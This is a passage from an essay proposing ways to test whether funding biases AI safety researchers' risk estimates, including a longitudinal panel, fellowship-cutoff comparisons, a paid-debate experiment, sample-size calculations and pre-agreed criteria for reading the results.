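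Lundh and colleagues think there is an industry bias that the standard checks on a trial's methods don't detect, although companies might simply sponsor trials of better drugs. More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the industry's product in 92.1% of trials with only industry funding and 80.1% of trials with mixed funding. That difference, about 1.06 in log-odds, shows that differences between funders can be large. It can't be compared directly with the critics' 1.56, because it measures how often trials succeed rather than how far anyone's belief moves.

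Funders can also influence a paper's conclusions without improving its results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* looked at animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol. Researchers without industry money found larger benefits, yet the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 papers with industry money and 21 of 28 without it. That difference in conclusions could be due to chance.

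Someone could do the same with papers on AI safety. Readers who don't know who funded a paper would rate how alarming its data are, and other readers would rate how alarming its conclusions are. If papers funded by safety donors drew more alarming conclusions from equally alarming data, that would be good evidence of inflation. Papers funded by AI companies might show the opposite.

The comparison would be much rougher than in medicine. Trials of one drug usually measure similar things, whereas one AI paper might test whether models lie and another whether they can hack a server. Safety donors and AI companies also fund so much of this research that there would be few neutral papers to compare. And the method measures only what people publish, so it could miss a researcher who writes careful papers but gives an inflated risk estimate in an interview.

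### A panel that begins before the first grant

The panel of people leaving AI safety described earlier would be more useful if it also followed people entering the field. Researchers would recruit students on introductory AI safety courses, applicants for fellowships and doctoral students in machine learning, along with people who already work in AI safety. The first questionnaire would ask them to estimate the risk and to say which arguments they accept, how much they have read, and what other jobs they could get.

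After three years of repeated questionnaires, some students would have taken their first safety job. The analysts would compare each of them with students who had been equally worried and equally well informed at the start but had gone into other work. If the new safety staff had been more worried than other students before anyone paid them, that would be selection. If their estimates then rose more than those of the matched group, the cause could be money, new colleagues or new knowledge. Repeating the questions about arguments and reading would help separate these explanations.

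A standing panel would also provide recent estimates from before the next funding shock. When FTX collapsed, nobody had these for the researchers who lost their grants. The panel's organisers could send an extra questionnaire within a week of a similar collapse, before much other news had arrived, and repeat it six months later.

The study's main weakness is that people still choose when to join and leave. It would also take years, and some critics would reasonably ask who had funded it. It might be best for a safety donor and someone who thinks the field exaggerates to split the cost and both approve the questions in advance.

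### Applicants on either side of a cutoff

Funders already run something close to an experiment when they score applicants and fund those above a cutoff. Suppose a fellowship scores applications out of 100 and accepts everyone with at least 70. Applicants who score 69 and 71 are probably very similar, but only the second gets the money. If AI risk estimates a few years later differ sharply between people just below the cutoff and people just above it, the fellowship is the likely cause.

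Applicants would agree to take part when they applied, and an outside organisation would collect their risk estimates before the decision. The organisation would have to promise that the funder would never see the estimates, because applicants have a reason to sound worried on the application form. It would then ask again after one, two and three years. The analysts would plot the change in each person's estimate against her score, fit a line on each side of the cutoff, and measure the jump between them. A lottery among the borderline applicants would be even better, because the analysts would not need to fit lines.

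Rejected applicants often find money elsewhere, which weakens the comparison. Suppose 80% of applicants just above the cutoff have a paid safety job a year later, but so do 30% of those just below it. The fellowship has then changed whether someone has such a job for only half of the applicants near the cutoff. If having the job raises a person's risk estimate by 0.5 in log-odds, the average estimate will jump by only 0.25 at the cutoff.

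A fellowship provides training and colleagues who worry about AI risk, as well as a salary. Offering rejected applicants the same course would remove the difference in training. Another option is to study renewals, comparing researchers who just win a second grant with those who just miss one. Both groups have had the same training, so money explains more of any difference that develops between them. But researchers who just miss may apply again the next year, so they may still have a reason to please the donor.

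### An experiment with assigned sides

The third study would be the quickest, because it could use people who have no stake in AI.

1. Recruit students who know some machine learning but have never worked on AI safety, and ask for their risk estimates.
2. Randomly assign each of them to argue that the danger is serious, to argue that it is exaggerated, or to judge the debates.
3. Give everyone the same reading. Half of the debaters learn their side before they read it and half afterwards.
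4. Pay debaters for persuading the judges. Some debate once, while others argue the same side every week for two months.
5. Ask everyone for new estimates, along with forecasts that somebody will be able to check within weeks, such as how a new model will do on a test.
6. Ask again a month after the last debate.

The fourth step addresses the biggest gap in the existing experiments by testing whether bias grows as people keep arguing. If two months of arguing produced no more bias than one debate, it would be harder to believe that a career produces much more. The small effect among competitive debaters would be much less reassuring if the bias grew every week.

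For the forecasts, the organisers could use Schwardmann and colleagues' payment rule:

*chance of winning the prize = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 20% and reports 20% has an 84% chance of winning a €50 prize. If she reports 40% instead, her chance of winning falls to 80%. Doubling her estimate therefore lowers her expected winnings by only about €2, which is a weak incentive to be honest. Nobody can check the risk estimate itself, so it would need a different method, such as paying people to match another group's median.

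The experiment could show that being paid to argue about AI risk biases people, but not that this has already happened to safety researchers, who chose their side and may have had good reasons.

### How many people would it take?

Suppose the true difference between a funded and an unfunded group is 0.5 in log-odds, enough to raise an estimate from 5% to 8%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups of equal size that answer once, the standard formula is:

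*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²*

Here SD is the standard deviation of people's estimates in log-odds. If the SD is 1.5, each group needs 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 0.25, or about 141 people.

Asking the same people twice helps, because much of the variation comes from lasting disagreements between people, which cancel out when each person's first answer is subtracted from their second. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, the variance of the change is 2 × 2.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9, and each group needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.9 / 0.25, or about 57 people. If the correlation over three years is only 0.5, asking twice has no advantage and each group needs 141 people again.

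The 1.5 is an assumption, but the surveys described earlier give some idea of the real figure. At the 2026 summit of AI safety leaders, the middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, a range of 1.8 in log-odds. If the answers followed a bell curve on that scale, their standard deviation was about 1.35. Machine-learning authors disagree much more. In 2023 their median answer to AI Impacts' general question was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 if their answers also followed a bell curve on the same scale.

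| Standard deviation | Answers per person | True difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (assumed) | One | 0.5 | 141 |
| 1.35 (safety leaders) | One | 0.5 | 114 |
| 2.4 (machine-learning authors) | One | 0.5 | 362 |
| 1.5 | Two, with a correlation of 0.8 | 0.5 | 57 |
| 1.5 | One | 1.56 | 15 |

The last row matters most for this dispute. If grants raise estimates from 5% to 20%, a well-matched comparison of 15 funded and 15 unfunded people would probably detect the effect. Cost is therefore a poor reason not to test the critics' strongest claim. The hard part is finding funded and unfunded people who are otherwise comparable.

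Ruling out an effect takes more people than detecting it. A study with 57 people in each group could easily find no significant difference and still have an effect of 0.5 within its margin of error. If the true effect is zero, the panel needs about 76 people per group for an 80% chance that its 95% confidence interval will exclude both 0.5 and −0.5.

Fewer people will leave the field than stay, so it makes sense to compare each leaver with several stayers. With four stayers for every leaver, 48 leavers would give about the same statistical power as 76 leavers matched with one stayer each. If 5% of the panel moves to unrelated work each year and three-quarters of those people keep answering, the organisers would need to start with about 450 people to have 48 usable leavers after three years.

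Recruiting enough people may be the hardest part. Otzipka and Volbert wanted 206 participants and ended up with 159, partly because 78 volunteers failed a short knowledge test on the subject. AI safety is also a small field, and a cutoff study would need even more people. If the fellowship changes the situation of only half the applicants, the study needs four times as many people, or about 226 on each side of the cutoff, even if everyone had given an earlier estimate. Several funders would have to pool their applicants over a few years.

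### Results to agree on in advance

Critics and safety researchers should agree on the rules, including ones that look trivial, before anyone sees the answers. For example, an answer of 0% has no finite log-odds, so it has to be recorded as some small positive number. If ten people in a group of 141 say 0%, recording their answers as 0.01% rather than 0.1% lowers the group's average log-odds by 0.16, a third of the effect the study is meant to detect.

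Both sides should also write down how likely they think each result is. They might agree to give the experiment that assigns people to sides less weight than the others, since its participants aren't safety researchers.

In the table below, "higher", "rise" and "fall" mean that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is more than 0.5 log-odds from zero in that direction. "No difference" means that the whole interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Any other result would leave the question open.

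| Comparison | Favours incentive inflation | Favours the evidence-driven account | Suggests another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who take a first safety job, and equally worried people who don't | The new staff's estimates rise relative to the others' | No difference in how much they change | New staff were much more worried than other students before they applied, which suggests selection |
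| People who leave safety work for unrelated jobs, and matched people who stay | The leavers' estimates fall relative to the stayers' | No difference after three years, in anonymous answers | The leavers' estimates fell before they decided to go, which suggests that doubt made them leave |
| Researchers who lose a grant for reasons unrelated to AI, and those who keep theirs | Those who lost the grant fall relative to the others, once they stop expecting another | No difference | Both groups fall equally, which suggests that they are reacting to news |
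| Applicants just above and just below a cutoff | Those just above are higher, even when both groups have had the same training | No difference, although far more of those above the cutoff have safety jobs | The gap disappears when rejected applicants take the same course, which suggests learning |
| Students paid to argue that the danger is serious, and neutral judges | The debaters are higher, and the gap grows with each week of arguing | No difference, even after two months | The gap disappears within a month, which suggests an effect too brief to explain much about careers |
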